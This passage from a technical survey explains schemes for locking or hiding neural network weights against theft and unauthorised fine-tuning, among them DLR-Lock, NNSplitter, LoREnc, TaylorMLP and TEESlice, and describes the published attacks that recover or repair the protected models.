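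$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[L_A(\phi(\theta))\big]}_{\text{what the owner trains for}} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \underbrace{\min_{\phi}\; L_A(\phi(\theta))}_{\text{what the thief gets}}$$

The minimum covers every procedure the thief has the resources to run, including ones nobody had thought of when the owner released the model. The owner has to commit to one set of weights, while the thief can run an attack five times and keep the best result. Training against more simulated attackers should help, but each one adds to the compute required, and the owner can never include every possible attacker.

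### DLR-Lock

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) present DLR-Lock, a method developed at Apple that doesn't use simulated attackers. It relies on a difference between running a network and training it. A chip running a network can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. During training, the chip has to keep those outputs or recalculate them, because it then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. A network with many thin layers can therefore take little memory and computation to run but much more of one or the other to train.

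A language model alternates between attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces every feed-forward block with a long chain of small steps:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \alpha_i\, U_i\, \sigma\big(V_i\, \mathrm{norm}(h_i)\big)$$

The list $h_i$ has $d$ numbers. The step rescales it, $V_i$ reduces it to $r$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, $U_i$ expands the result back to $d$ numbers, and $\alpha_i$ is a learned multiplier. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, $d$ is 1,024 and each feed-forward block has about 9.4 million weights. With $r = 32$, a step has only about 66,600 weights, so a chain of 141 steps has about as many weights as one feed-forward block.

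The owner first trains each chain separately to imitate the block it replaces. The chains' small errors add up, and for Qwen3-0.6B they raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 21.5 to 182. The owner then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. This joint training lowered perplexity to 23.4, and three times as much of it lowered perplexity to 21.5.

Larger models lost more knowledge when locked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.8% for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 55.4% to 48.5% for the one with 1.7 billion weights, and from 73.0% to 58.1% for the one with 8 billion. Few customers would accept that last drop. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute it to too little training for the model's size and to not having Alibaba's original data. They also trained three models themselves, locked them on the same data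 and found much smaller losses. But those models scored near chance on MMLU before locking, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The chains also slow the model down, since each step can't start until the previous one finishes. With specially written code, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 1.22 times as long as the original to read texts of 32,000 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for texts of about 1,000 tokens. Chains of 35 steps cut these figures to 1.04 and 1.24.

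Sakamoto and colleagues measured resistance by fine-tuning locked and unlocked models on Wikipedia text at several learning rates. They compared how much fine-tuning each needed to reach the locked model's best loss. The locked models never matched the best loss of the unlocked ones.

| Model | Extra training text | Extra computation, at least | Extra GPU time with ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
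| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8× | 6.4× | 109× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0× | 13.3× | 189× |
| Own model, 0.6B | 2.5× | 3.3× | 62× |
| Own model, 1.7B | 3.1× | 4.2× | 48× |
| Own model, 8B | 2.4× | 3.1× | 40× |

The effort required of a thief would fall between the last two columns, because a competent engineer could write faster training code. The resistance also varied with the task. On program code, the locked models needed only about 1.6 times as much text and had no clear disadvantage in the final result.

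Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the higher loss to a mismatch between the new blocks and training recipes meant for the old ones, because a chain with a single wide step gave the same gap between locked and unlocked models as the long chains did. Longer chains do add memory use and time. The gap in loss looks less secure than the gap in time, since somebody may find a recipe that suits the new blocks.

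They also tried attacks that exploit knowledge of the method. A thief can save memory by recalculating intermediate results, but this takes about a third more computation, which the table already includes. Freezing the chains and training only the other weights doesn't avoid the problem, because the calculation must still pass backwards through every step. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular technique that trains small added matrices, ended with a loss of 2.64, compared with 2.50 for fine-tuning the whole locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked one.

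The most serious attack reverses the owner's procedure by training ordinary blocks to imitate the chains. It works, but for Qwen3-0.6B it took $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, slightly more than locking the model had taken and about 50 times as many as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The recovered model was still improving at that point. A thief without the owner's data does somewhat worse, because imitation training on other web text was less efficient at every amount of compute tested.

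For a model this small, though, the attack takes little compute in absolute terms. An H100 running at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish in about five hours, not counting the time to run the locked model for comparison. The thief then has an ordinary model that anyone can fine-tune with little compute.

### A key for editing

DLR-Lock has no key that would make the published file easy to fine-tune again. *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT student report by Choi, proposes one. The published model works normally for everybody, but the owner expresses its weights in secret coordinates, and only someone who knows those coordinates can make certain changes easily.

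A network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them computes $xAB$. The owner can pick a random rotation $R$ of the $d$ numbers that pass between the layers and publish $A' = AR$ and $B' = R^\top B$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity, $A'B' = AB$ and the outputs are the same.

Now suppose a useful edit consists of turning individual internal features up or down. In the original coordinates, this takes a diagonal matrix $D$ with only $d$ numbers to set. In the published coordinates, the same edit is

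$$R^\top D R,$$

which usually has entries everywhere. With two features, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees can turn

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{into}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A thief whose method changes only the diagonal can't make any part of this edit.

Choi proves how well this works on average. If the entries of $D$ add up to zero, the expected share of the edit (by squared size) that stays on the diagonal is

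$$\frac{2}{d+2}.$$

For 1,024 features, that is about 0.2%. This is because each diagonal entry of the rotated matrix is a randomly weighted average of the entries of $D$, in which positive and negative entries nearly cancel. The condition on the sum is necessary because a change that scales all features equally is the same in any coordinates.

The proof covers only this linear network and thieves who make only diagonal edits. Choi sums up the limits by saying that secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". The rank of a matrix is, roughly, the number of independent directions in which it acts, and a rotation doesn't change it. LoRA can therefore make the hidden edit if the thief gives it a high enough rank. Full fine-tuning also gets around the defence, as does training a new model on the old one's answers. A thief who has a public ancestor of the stolen model can try to recover $R$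 by aligning the two models' weights.

Choi also considers replacing the rotation with a matrix that stretches some directions far more than others, which makes ordinary training slow or unstable. Sakamoto and colleagues had rejected similar tricks because a thief who knows the method can multiply the two altered matrices together and split the product into two balanced matrices.

### What a higher cost is worth

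Qi and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect defences may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare this to safe ratings, where "TL-15" means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though the safe can be broken, because it states the tools and the time. Testers could rate protected weights similarly, by the number of fine-tuning examples and GPU-hours they withstand, provided that the testers search for attacks as hard as a thief would.

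For a lock, however, the benefit depends on how much compute the repair would otherwise take. If removing a password lock takes a minute of GPU time, even the largest factor in the table above would raise that to only about three hours. DLR-Lock might not slow removal that much, either. When Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned their own models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the locked and unlocked versions reached 90% accuracy within ten steps of each other, though each step took longer for the locked ones. The researchers suggest that the models already contained most of what the task required, which is also true of a password-locked model.

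SOPHON's approach is in principle better suited to this purpose, because the owner could simulate the repair itself. But SOPHON restricted tasks the network had never learned. Blocking access to an ability that has to stay in the weights for paying customers is probably harder, and the retests of TAR and RepNoise give little reason to expect that such a block would survive an attacker who can choose any method.

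A thief may also have to make the extra effort only once. Whoever turns a DLR-Lock model back into an ordinary one can pass it on, and others can then fine-tune it with the usual effort. A tenfold increase in the effort of fine-tuning would matter more if repairing the stolen model took a large training job, as it might if the owner had left years of private training out of the stolen file. In that case, though, the missing training would already provide most of the protection.

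## Weights altered at secret positions

An owner can also damage a model's weights after training and keep the instructions for repairing them as the key. This usually takes much less computation than training a model to resist fine-tuning, and it works on models that someone else trained. Some designs scramble every weight, while others scramble only a few hundred out of millions, so the amount of usable material left to a thief varies widely.

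### Scrambling every weight

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, treat each weight as a string of bits and encrypt it separately. The owner stores one short master key, and a fixed procedure called a key schedule turns it into a separate key $k_i$ for every weight $w_i$. The locked weight is

$$w_i' = S(w_i \oplus k_i).$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means flipping the bits of $w_i$ wherever $k_i$ has a 1, and $S$ is a public table that replaces each byte with another. Deep-Lock uses the table from AES, the standard cipher. If a byte of the weight is 60 and the key byte is 111, flipping the bits gives 83, and the table replaces 83 with 237. Someone with the key looks up 237 in the reverse table and flips the same bits to get 60 again.

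The right key restored the original accuracy in all three networks tested, and random wrong keys reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The networks were tiny, with 86,166 to 1,250,858 weights.

Because the table is public, anyone can reverse it, and only the keys $k_i$ protect the weights. Alam and Mukhopadhyay also took the key schedule from AES. In its most common form, that schedule expands 16 bytes into 176, enough for 44 weights of four bytes each, and they don't explain how they produce enough keys for a million weights. If they simply continue the schedule, a public rule determines each part from the previous 16 bytes. A thief who knew four neighbouring weights exactly, perhaps because the owner had left one layer of a public model unchanged, could then work out all the other keys. A modern cipher that produces a long stream of key bits would avoid this.

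Deep-Lock decrypts the weights again for every query so that the unlocked model doesn't stay in memory. Someone with the device could still copy the decrypted weights while they are in use, as with any encrypted file.

### A few hundred damaged weights

NNSplitter, the lock by Zhou and colleagues that damages about 0.002% of the weights in ResNet-18, chooses them in four steps:

1. Pick a value $c$ close to zero, such as −0.0012. Only weights within a tiny distance of $c$ (here 0.00008) are eligible.
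2. Let a small separate network choose filters in each layer. It learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the further the accuracy falls.
3. Change eligible weights in those filters to make the errors as large as possible, with a penalty for every weight changed. The new values must stay within 95% of the original range, so that none of them is conspicuously large.
4. Repeat until the accuracy stops falling.

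The damaged weights all started out almost equal, so the key needs only their positions and the single number $c$, or 301 numbers for 300 damaged weights. Putting $c$ back at every position restored the accuracy to within 0.01 percentage points of the original in all nine combinations of model and dataset. When a customer runs the model, the fast chip multiplies by the damaged weights and the TEE corrects the affected outputs.

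Sharing one value also helps a thief, who only has to find the positions and put a number near zero in each. Finding them should be easy with a public ancestor, because a damaged weight will be near zero in the public model and often much larger in the stolen one. Without an ancestor, the thief has to look for irregularities. *MirageNet* (2026) cites a finding from GroupCover, another protection system, that a model's weights form smooth curves when sorted and that partial damage shows up as anomalies. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 attack on locked language models also undoes this kind of sparse damage.

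The NNSplitter paper tests a cruder attack, which cuts all large weights back to a chosen maximum. Lowering the maximum raised accuracy at first, but accuracy never reached 50% because a low maximum also damages unaltered weights.

### Chance accuracy and lost information

A network can do no better than guessing and still contain what it learned, because accuracy measures only the final output. Suppose an owner adds a million to the score that a ten-class network gives to "cat". The network now answers "cat" every time and is right about 10% of the time on a balanced test. Everything it learned about the other nine classes is still in the file, and a thief can restore the network's accuracy by changing one number.

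In the NNSplitter experiments, changing 275 randomly chosen weights of ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy only from 93.07% to 91.35%, while changing 275 carefully chosen weights lowered it to 10%. The accuracy differs because the errors spread differently. Concentrating the changes in the first layer of another network also made its accuracy collapse, but fine-tuning easily restored it.

The key for those 275 weights fits in about 830 bytes. A short key isn't a weakness in itself, since Deep-Lock's master key can be as short as 16 bytes. But as with scrambled images, restoring only some of the weights may raise accuracy, so a thief could tell whether the search is going well.

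### How much to keep secret

Damaging more weights leaves the thief with fewer intact ones but makes the key larger. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recording a position takes 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. If each weight takes 16 bits, each secret entry adds 36 bits to the key. If every entry is secret, the key doesn't need to record positions.

| Share kept secret | Secret entries | Size of key | Entries still readable | Key for a model with 8 billion weights |
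|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 20 | 90 bytes | 999,980 | 1 MB |
| 1% | 10,000 | 45 kB | 990,000 | 490 MB |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 2 MB | None | 16 GB |

(Positions in the larger model take 33 bits each.)

With 20 secret entries, the key takes less than 120 bytes, and using a shared value, as NNSplitter does, would cut it to 52 bytes. There are about $4 \times 10^{101}$ ways to choose the 20 positions, but a thief who can recognise damaged entries doesn't have to search through them.

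When 1% of the weights are secret, the protection depends on which ones the owner chooses. A network may work almost as well without 10,000 of its small weights but fail without its 10,000 largest. The key also becomes awkward to store, since the table puts it at 490 MB and NNSplitter puts the secure memory available to trusted applications at around 10 MB.

If every weight is encrypted, the thief learns nothing from the stored numbers, but the key is as large as the model. Deep-Lock avoids this by generating the long key from a short one. The chip still can't use any of the stored weights until it has decrypted them.

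### Withholding the largest components

The table assumes that an entry is either secret or readable. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, instead change every entry by removing a simple pattern from the whole matrix. Any matrix is a sum of such patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The strengths $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ run from largest to smallest. For example,

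$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the owner withholds the first pattern, the file contains only the second, and every entry is wrong. LoREnc normally withholds the four strongest patterns from each protected matrix. For the million-weight matrix above, these amount to 8,000 numbers, or 16 kB. The other 996 patterns are still in the file, and anyone can extract them with standard software, but a count of readable entries wouldn't reflect this.

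Customers get the missing patterns with an adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. LoREnc combines the patterns with the adapter, splits off the strongest part of the result as a key for the TEE, and stores the rest on the device. With the key, the adapted model works as before, apart from rounding errors. The general model remains broken without an adapter, even for paying customers.

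Ahn and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Locking reduced the CLIP score, an automatic rating of how well a picture fits its description, from 0.267 to 0.118. On a Samsung phone, the lock added 0.22% to the running time of the part they measured. Locking also raised Llama 3's perplexity by 8,793. Sana-0.6B, a smaller image model, could still produce recognisable dogs and aeroplanes after losing four patterns per matrix. Its pictures became meaningless only after it lost 16.

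Ahn and colleagues aim for practical resistance and don't claim that recovery is cryptographically impossible. A locked model fine-tuned from a public one would be seriously vulnerable here too. Light fine-tuning probably changes the strongest patterns only slightly, so a thief could calculate them from the public model and add them to the stolen one. The published tests don't include this attack.

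### Updating a locked model

Owners often fine-tune a model after releasing it, and this can undo a lock because ordinary training on a new task adjusts all the weights, including the damaged ones. The owner then has to lock the model again and send customers a new copy. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ADALOC, which avoids this by changing only the part of the model that serves as the key.

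ADALOC ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their weights' absolute values and uses the top 5% as the key. The locked copy has zeros in their place. To update the model, the owner trains only the key and sends customers the new values. The locked file they already have does not change.

The zeros in the locked weights reveal which positions were altered. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief has the locked weights, the architecture and up to 20% of the training data, and can alter the model in any way. They trust the TEE that holds the key. However, they don't analyse thieves who exploit the rule for choosing the key. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should assume the thief knows that each missing neuron was among the largest in its layer.

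Training only the key worked well for images. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, ResNet-152 reached 88.88% accuracy, compared with 87.35% after full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Language models sometimes did worse with key-only training. DeBERTa's accuracy on a collection of tweets was 66.20%, compared with 74.50% after full fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues also trained ResNet-152 on handwritten digits, locked it with four methods, and then adapted it to other images. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the NNSplitter version was 93.40% accurate without the key and 94.27% accurate with it, while the ADALOC version was 10.00% accurate without the key. Ordinary training repaired the damage from the other locks, but the owner could have locked those updated models again before releasing them. ADALOC avoids this step by leaving the newly trained part out of the file.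 This makes it more convenient for the owner, but not necessarily harder to break.

Leaving out the key's neurons can protect the owner's work very well if the owner starts from a public model and confines all private training to those neurons. This is the same idea as using the fine-tuning changes $\Delta W$ as the key, but with those changes limited to a small part of the network. If the other 95% of neurons came from the owner's expensive training, the thief still gets most of what that training produced.

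Wang and colleagues prove that removing the largest weights limits how much a network's output can vary. Removing the largest 5% of weights in each of 50 layers cuts the main term of their upper limit on this variation to at most 8% of its former value. This helps explain why the locked network fails, but it doesn't show that the missing neurons are hard to replace.

### Fine-tuning tests

The designers of all four locks tried to repair their own locked models by fine-tuning:

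| Lock | Model and task | Thief's data | Locked | After fine-tuning | Original or unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Three small image networks | 10% of training set | Chance | Chance | Accuracy unaffected by locking |
| NNSplitter | VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 10% of training set | 10.78% | 48.75% | 92.39% |
| LoREnc | Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP score | 100,000 pictures | 0.118 | 0.231 | 0.267 |
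| ADALOC | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Up to 20% of training data | 10.01% | 28.3% | 92.60% |
| ADALOC | CIFAR-10 | Up to 20% of training data | 10.00% | 26.6% | 91.26% |
| ADALOC | CIFAR-100 | Up to 20% of training data | 1.02% | 6.1% | 88.88% |

The low scores for Deep-Lock and ADALOC are less impressive than they look, because these thieves would probably have done better without the stolen weights. Ten per cent of MNIST is 6,000 handwritten digits, enough to train a new network that reads most others correctly. Deep-Lock scrambles even the bits that set a weight's order of magnitude, so the locked weights are a very poor starting point for training, and a thief would fail to improve on them whether the cipher was strong or weak. Someone with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images could fine-tune a public image network and almost certainly score far above 26.6%.

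Alam and Mukhopadhyay compare Deep-Lock with HPNN, an earlier lock that relies on a key built into the chip. Fine-tuning on 10% of the data brought HPNN's accuracy to 82.43% on Fashion-MNIST and 78.53% on CIFAR-10. Without a black-box baseline, it isn't clear how much of that accuracy came from the stolen weights rather than the new training.

The same question arises for NNSplitter's 48.75%. *LymphNode* (2026), which describes a lock added to a finished network, reports that fine-tuning on 10% of CIFAR-10 brought its own model to 52.46% accuracy and a passport-locked one to 54.89%. Two models locked with ordinary hidden triggers reached about 53%. The locks are very different but the scores are similar, so the scores may mostly reflect what this kind of fine-tuning can achieve with 5,000 images. More specialised attacks can do much better, as the forged passports described earlier show.

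Ahn and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, because they attacked two locks on the same model, Stable Diffusion. When NNSplitter protected the model with 2,295 secrets, fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures restored its CLIP score to the original 0.267. With LoREnc, the same number of pictures gave a score of 0.159, but a single pass through 100,000 pictures restored about three quarters of the score that LoREnc had removed. Withholding 64 patterns instead of four held the score to 0.187, but increased the running time on the phone by 28%.

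### Weights in a slower form

Wang, Chuang and colleagues designed TaylorMLP (*Taylor Unswift*, 2024) to let anyone try a language model on private data without sending the data to the model's owner. The published version would be too slow for large-scale use, and customers who wanted full speed would have to ask for the real weights.

The method changes the second matrix in each feed-forward block. Normally, the block adds a stored bias $b$ to a number $z$, applies a fixed function $f$ and multiplies the result by a weight $w$. TaylorMLP replaces the function with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates it near a chosen point $z_0$:

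$$w \cdot f(z+b) \approx \sum_{n=0}^{N} \underbrace{w \cdot \frac{f^{(n)}(z_0+b)}{n!}}_{\text{published}}\,(z-z_0)^n$$

The owner publishes the marked products and withholds $w$ and $b$. More terms make the answer more accurate but take longer to calculate. Llama-3-8B matched its original average accuracy with $N = 4$ and took 4.3 times as long per token. Mistral-7B needed $N = 8$ and took 8.7 times as long.

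The published products contain enough information for a thief to calculate the protected weights. Wang and colleagues called recovering the weights infeasible, and their tests seemed to support this, but the tests measured how hard it is to relearn a billion missing weights from limited data. In one test, they replaced Mistral-7B's protected weights with random numbers and fine-tuned the model on the tasks used to test it. Its average score was 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. Training Llama-3-8B to imitate the original's outputs also failed.

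The attack by Yang and colleagues, which recovered nearly all the protected weights, is easiest to see with a simpler function. Suppose $f(x) = x^3$, the hidden weight is 5 and the hidden sum $z_0 + b$ is 2. The first two products after the constant term are

$$5 \cdot 3 \cdot 2^2 = 60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 5 \cdot 3 \cdot 2 = 30.$$

Dividing 60 by 30 gives the hidden sum, 2. The thief then knows that the weight was multiplied by $3 \cdot 2^2 = 12$, so the original weight was $60 / 12 = 5$. The functions in real language models are more complicated, so Yang and colleagues solved for the hidden sum numerically, which needed only an ordinary computer with no GPU. They couldn't recover a few weights because rounding errors made the division unreliable.

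Recovering the weights also removes the delay, so the attack defeats both of TaylorMLP's aims. Yang and colleagues prove that if a published model can't be run faster than intended, its original weights must be unrecoverable, because anyone who recovered them could run the model at full speed.

Yang and colleagues recommend that designers try to break their scheme before release, even if they have a security proof, because the proof may leave out something about the real system. If somebody breaks the scheme later, the owner can protect new models differently but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

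## Keeping part of the model in trusted hardware

If a customer's device has a trusted execution environment (TEE), the model's owner can hide some of the weights there and leave the others unaltered. The TEE stores and runs the hidden layers, the exposed processor runs the rest, and the two exchange intermediate results during each query. The hidden layers serve as the key, so someone who copies everything outside the TEE gets a network with those layers missing.

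Programmers often protect ordinary software this way. They put the small part that handles cryptographic keys in the TEE and leave the rest of the program outside. This works for a neural network only if a small part of it contains most of what is worth stealing. (A newer GPU with its own protection could run the whole model, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TEESlice*, put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, over 15 times that of a fast consumer card.)

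### Which part to hide

DarkneTZ (2020) hides the last layers to stop people from finding out whether a particular picture was in the training data. Its experiments suggested that only the last layers reveal this.

Serdab, from the same year, hides the first layers because their output no longer looks much like the original picture. This helps protect private photographs that a customer sends to somebody else's server, but it has little to do with preventing theft of the model.

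SOTER (2022) hides randomly chosen layers in the middle of the model and multiplies the weights of each exposed layer by a secret number. This disguise adds little computation, because scaling a layer's weights scales its output by the same number, and the TEE can divide by that number afterwards.

Magnitude (2022) hides the largest weights in every layer, because adding noise to a few weights can ruin a network's accuracy. As with NNSplitter, hiding these weights doesn't make them hard to replace.

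### An attacker with a public ancestor

Zhang and colleagues attacked one system of each kind, plus ShadowNet, which keeps the non-linear steps in the TEE and disguises the matrices outside it. In the designers' own tests of DarkneTZ and Magnitude, the thief didn't use a public model. In the new tests, the thief builds a surrogate in the usual way, replacing the hidden parts with layers from a public ancestor. The thief is limited to a number of queries equal to 1% of the training data, which is fewer than 500 for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

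The experiments tested three image networks on each of four datasets, for twelve cases in total. The last column below shows the thief's accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline, averaged over all twelve.

| What the TEE holds | System | Thief's accuracy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 95.91% | 4.28 |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 87.55% | 3.92 |
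| First four layers | Serdab | 93.94% | 4.03 |
| 20% of layers, chosen at random | SOTER | 92.61% | 3.76 |
| Largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 89.92% | 3.91 |
| Non-linear steps, with other layers disguised | ShadowNet | 91.58% | 4.28 |
| Whole model | None | 19.88% | 1.00 |

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline, compared with 4.24 times with no protection. The table uses their detailed figures, which are slightly higher for Serdab, ShadowNet and the unprotected model. Li and colleagues later added two networks, bringing the total to twenty cases, and got 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline, compared with 4.57 times with no protection.

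The multiples probably exaggerate how much the exposed weights help a thief, because a black-box thief with a public image network and several hundred labelled pictures should be able to beat the baseline accuracy of 20% on ten classes. But the thief's accuracy with the exposed weights doesn't depend on that baseline. On CIFAR-10, the thief's ResNet-18 came within nine percentage points of the unprotected model, whichever part the TEE held.

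DarkneTZ didn't do much better at the job it was designed for, which was hiding whether a picture was in the training data. An attacker answered correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 70% for an unprotected model and 50% for guessing.

### The search for a safe dividing line

An owner could respond by hiding more of the model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the theft with more and more of each model hidden, looking for the smallest share of the calculation the TEE would have to do to make stealing the exposed part no better than a black-box attack. The table gives some results from Li and colleagues' larger set of experiments, for two versions of the same network that differ mainly in depth.

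| Data | Hiding last layers, ResNet-18 | Hiding last layers, ResNet-34 | Hiding largest weights, ResNet-18 | Hiding largest weights, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces | 37% | 37% | 61% | 5% |

An owner who found that 5% was enough for ResNet-34 on faces could not rely on that figure for the same network on STL-10, or for ResNet-18 on faces. The only way to find the threshold for a new model is to attack it at many settings, and the result holds only for the attack that the owner tried.

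The line was also usually too far along to be of much use. Averaged over the twenty cases, the TEE had to do between 82% and 97% of the calculation, depending on what it hid. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE calculates about 30 times as slowly as a GPU. If the whole model takes 30 seconds in the TEE, moving 18% of it to the GPU cuts the time only to

$$0.82 \cdot 30 + 0.18 \cdot 1 \approx 25 \text{ seconds}.$$

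### Private training in every layer

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to owners fine-tuning a public model on private data before deciding what to hide. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer, so hiding a few layers hides only the part of the owner's additions $\Delta W$ that those layers contain.

To replace a hidden layer, the thief can also start from its public version, which is often close to the private one because fine-tuning tends to change weights only slightly. Some layers have no public version, such as a last layer for new classes, but they may be small. In a ten-class ResNet-18, the last layer has 5,130 of the more than 11 million weights. The other layers already turn each picture into features that suit the private task, so the thief needs only a few hundred answers to relearn most of what the last layer did.

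This may also explain why the dividing line moves. How much fine-tuning changes each layer presumably depends on how the private task differs from the public one, and that difference varies with each pair of model and dataset.

### TEESlice

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to divide the model before training it. In their system, TEESlice, the exposed weights never come into contact with private data:

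1. Take a public network as the backbone and leave its weights as they are.
2. Add many small private layers, called slices. Each takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds a nearby later one, and is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.
3. Train the slices on the private data. Each slice also has a learned multiplier that measures its importance, and the loss penalises complexity as well as errors.
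4. Remove the least important slices, retrain the others, and repeat for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

The GPU does the backbone's matrix multiplications, while the TEE runs the slices and the non-linear steps. Only weights that anyone can download are outside the TEE. As in the scheme that withholds $\Delta W$, the withheld weights are the key, but the slices make that key small enough to run inside the TEE rather than in ordinary memory.

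The traffic between the two chips could still give the slices away. Someone who sees enough of the numbers going into and out of a simple linear slice can solve for its weights, and can train an imitation of a more complicated one. The TEE therefore adds a random mask $r$ to whatever it sends the GPU. Take the toy layer from the start, where the input $(1, 2)$ should give $(5, 8)$, and let $r = (3, 5)$. The GPU receives $(4, 7)$ and returns $(19, 28)$. The TEE has already worked out that the mask alone gives $(14, 20)$, and subtracting this leaves $(5, 8)$. (The real system uses whole numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so that a masked number is equally likely to take any value.)

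The TEE also needs to detect false results from the GPU, which it can do without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list such as $s = (1, 1)$ and calculates $Ws = (3, 5)$ in advance. For the input $(1, 2)$, the correct answer multiplied by $s$ must equal $1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 5 = 13$. The GPU's answer $(5, 8)$ gives $5 + 8 = 13$, so it passes. A false answer would pass this test only by chance.

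### How well TEESlice works

Against TEESlice, the thief's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline in the original twelve cases and 1.32 times in the larger set. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the thief's accuracy was 31.40%, compared with 19.88% for the black-box thief, but on CIFAR-100 it was 10.90%, compared with 15.41%. These differences probably arose because the thief was training a different network. They can't come from stolen private weights, because none left the TEE. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000, they found no statistically significant difference between the two thieves.

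With TEESlice, the TEE did 4.95% of the calculation on average, and 3.44% in the larger set. On a desktop computer with an Intel TEE and an older Nvidia graphics card, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 when the whole model ran in the TEE and 103 to 495 when it ran unprotected on the GPU. The GPU accounted for only 3% of TEESlice's running time. Running the slices, moving data between the chips and doing the non-linear steps took up the rest, so a faster GPU would hardly help.

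Customers lose little accuracy in most cases. The average relative loss was 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained accuracy from switching to a better backbone. The loss was larger on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79% and ResNet-34 from 81.00% to 76.53%. Both drops exceed the 1% that the pruning rule is supposed to allow. An earlier system, eNNclave (2020), also used public weights outside the TEE but confined the private training to the last layer. Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 34% for it, which suggests that the privately trained parts have to extend into the middle of the network.

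TEESlice was as effective on BART, a language model from 2019. Over three tasks the thief averaged 55.49%, compared with 56.05% for the black-box thief and 81.46% with no protection. For larger language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA's small added matrices as the slices. Masks are a problem here, because attention blocks multiply two lists that both depend on the customer's text. With both lists masked, the GPU calculates

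$$(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q\,r_k + r_q\,k + r_q\,r_k.$$

The TEE can prepare only the last term in advance, and computing the two middle terms takes more work than computing $qk$ directly. Li and colleagues therefore replace some attention blocks with a variant that multiplies only by fixed weights. The variant is less accurate, so training determines how many blocks to replace.

TEESlice requires a good public backbone, and what the private data adds must fit into small slices. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own photographs or documents meets both conditions. For a company that trained its model from scratch, almost everything valuable would be in the backbone, so it would have nothing it could safely put outside the TEE.

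### SLIP

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a system developed mainly at Microsoft, divides individual matrices in a finished model and does not use a public backbone. Each divided matrix is a sum, $W = W_{\text{secret}} + W_{\text{exposed}}$. As in LoREnc, the owner withholds the strongest of the simple patterns that add up to the matrix, which form $W_{\text{secret}}$.

In the language models examined, the strengths of the patterns fall roughly exponentially in the important layers, so a few patterns may account for much of a matrix's effect. Applying those few also takes little computation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, ten patterns need about 82,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the exposed part. The owner has to withhold at least two patterns, because a device holder can calculate a single missing one from a few queries.

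The secret part runs on a trusted machine, which can be a TEE or the owner's server. For an input $a$ to a divided layer:

1. The trusted machine has already picked a random mask $r$ and calculated $rW_{\text{exposed}}$.
2. It sends $a + r$ to the device and calculates $aW_{\text{secret}}$ itself.
3. The device returns $(a + r)W_{\text{exposed}}$.
4. The trusted machine subtracts $rW_{\text{exposed}}$, adds its own part and applies the non-linear function.

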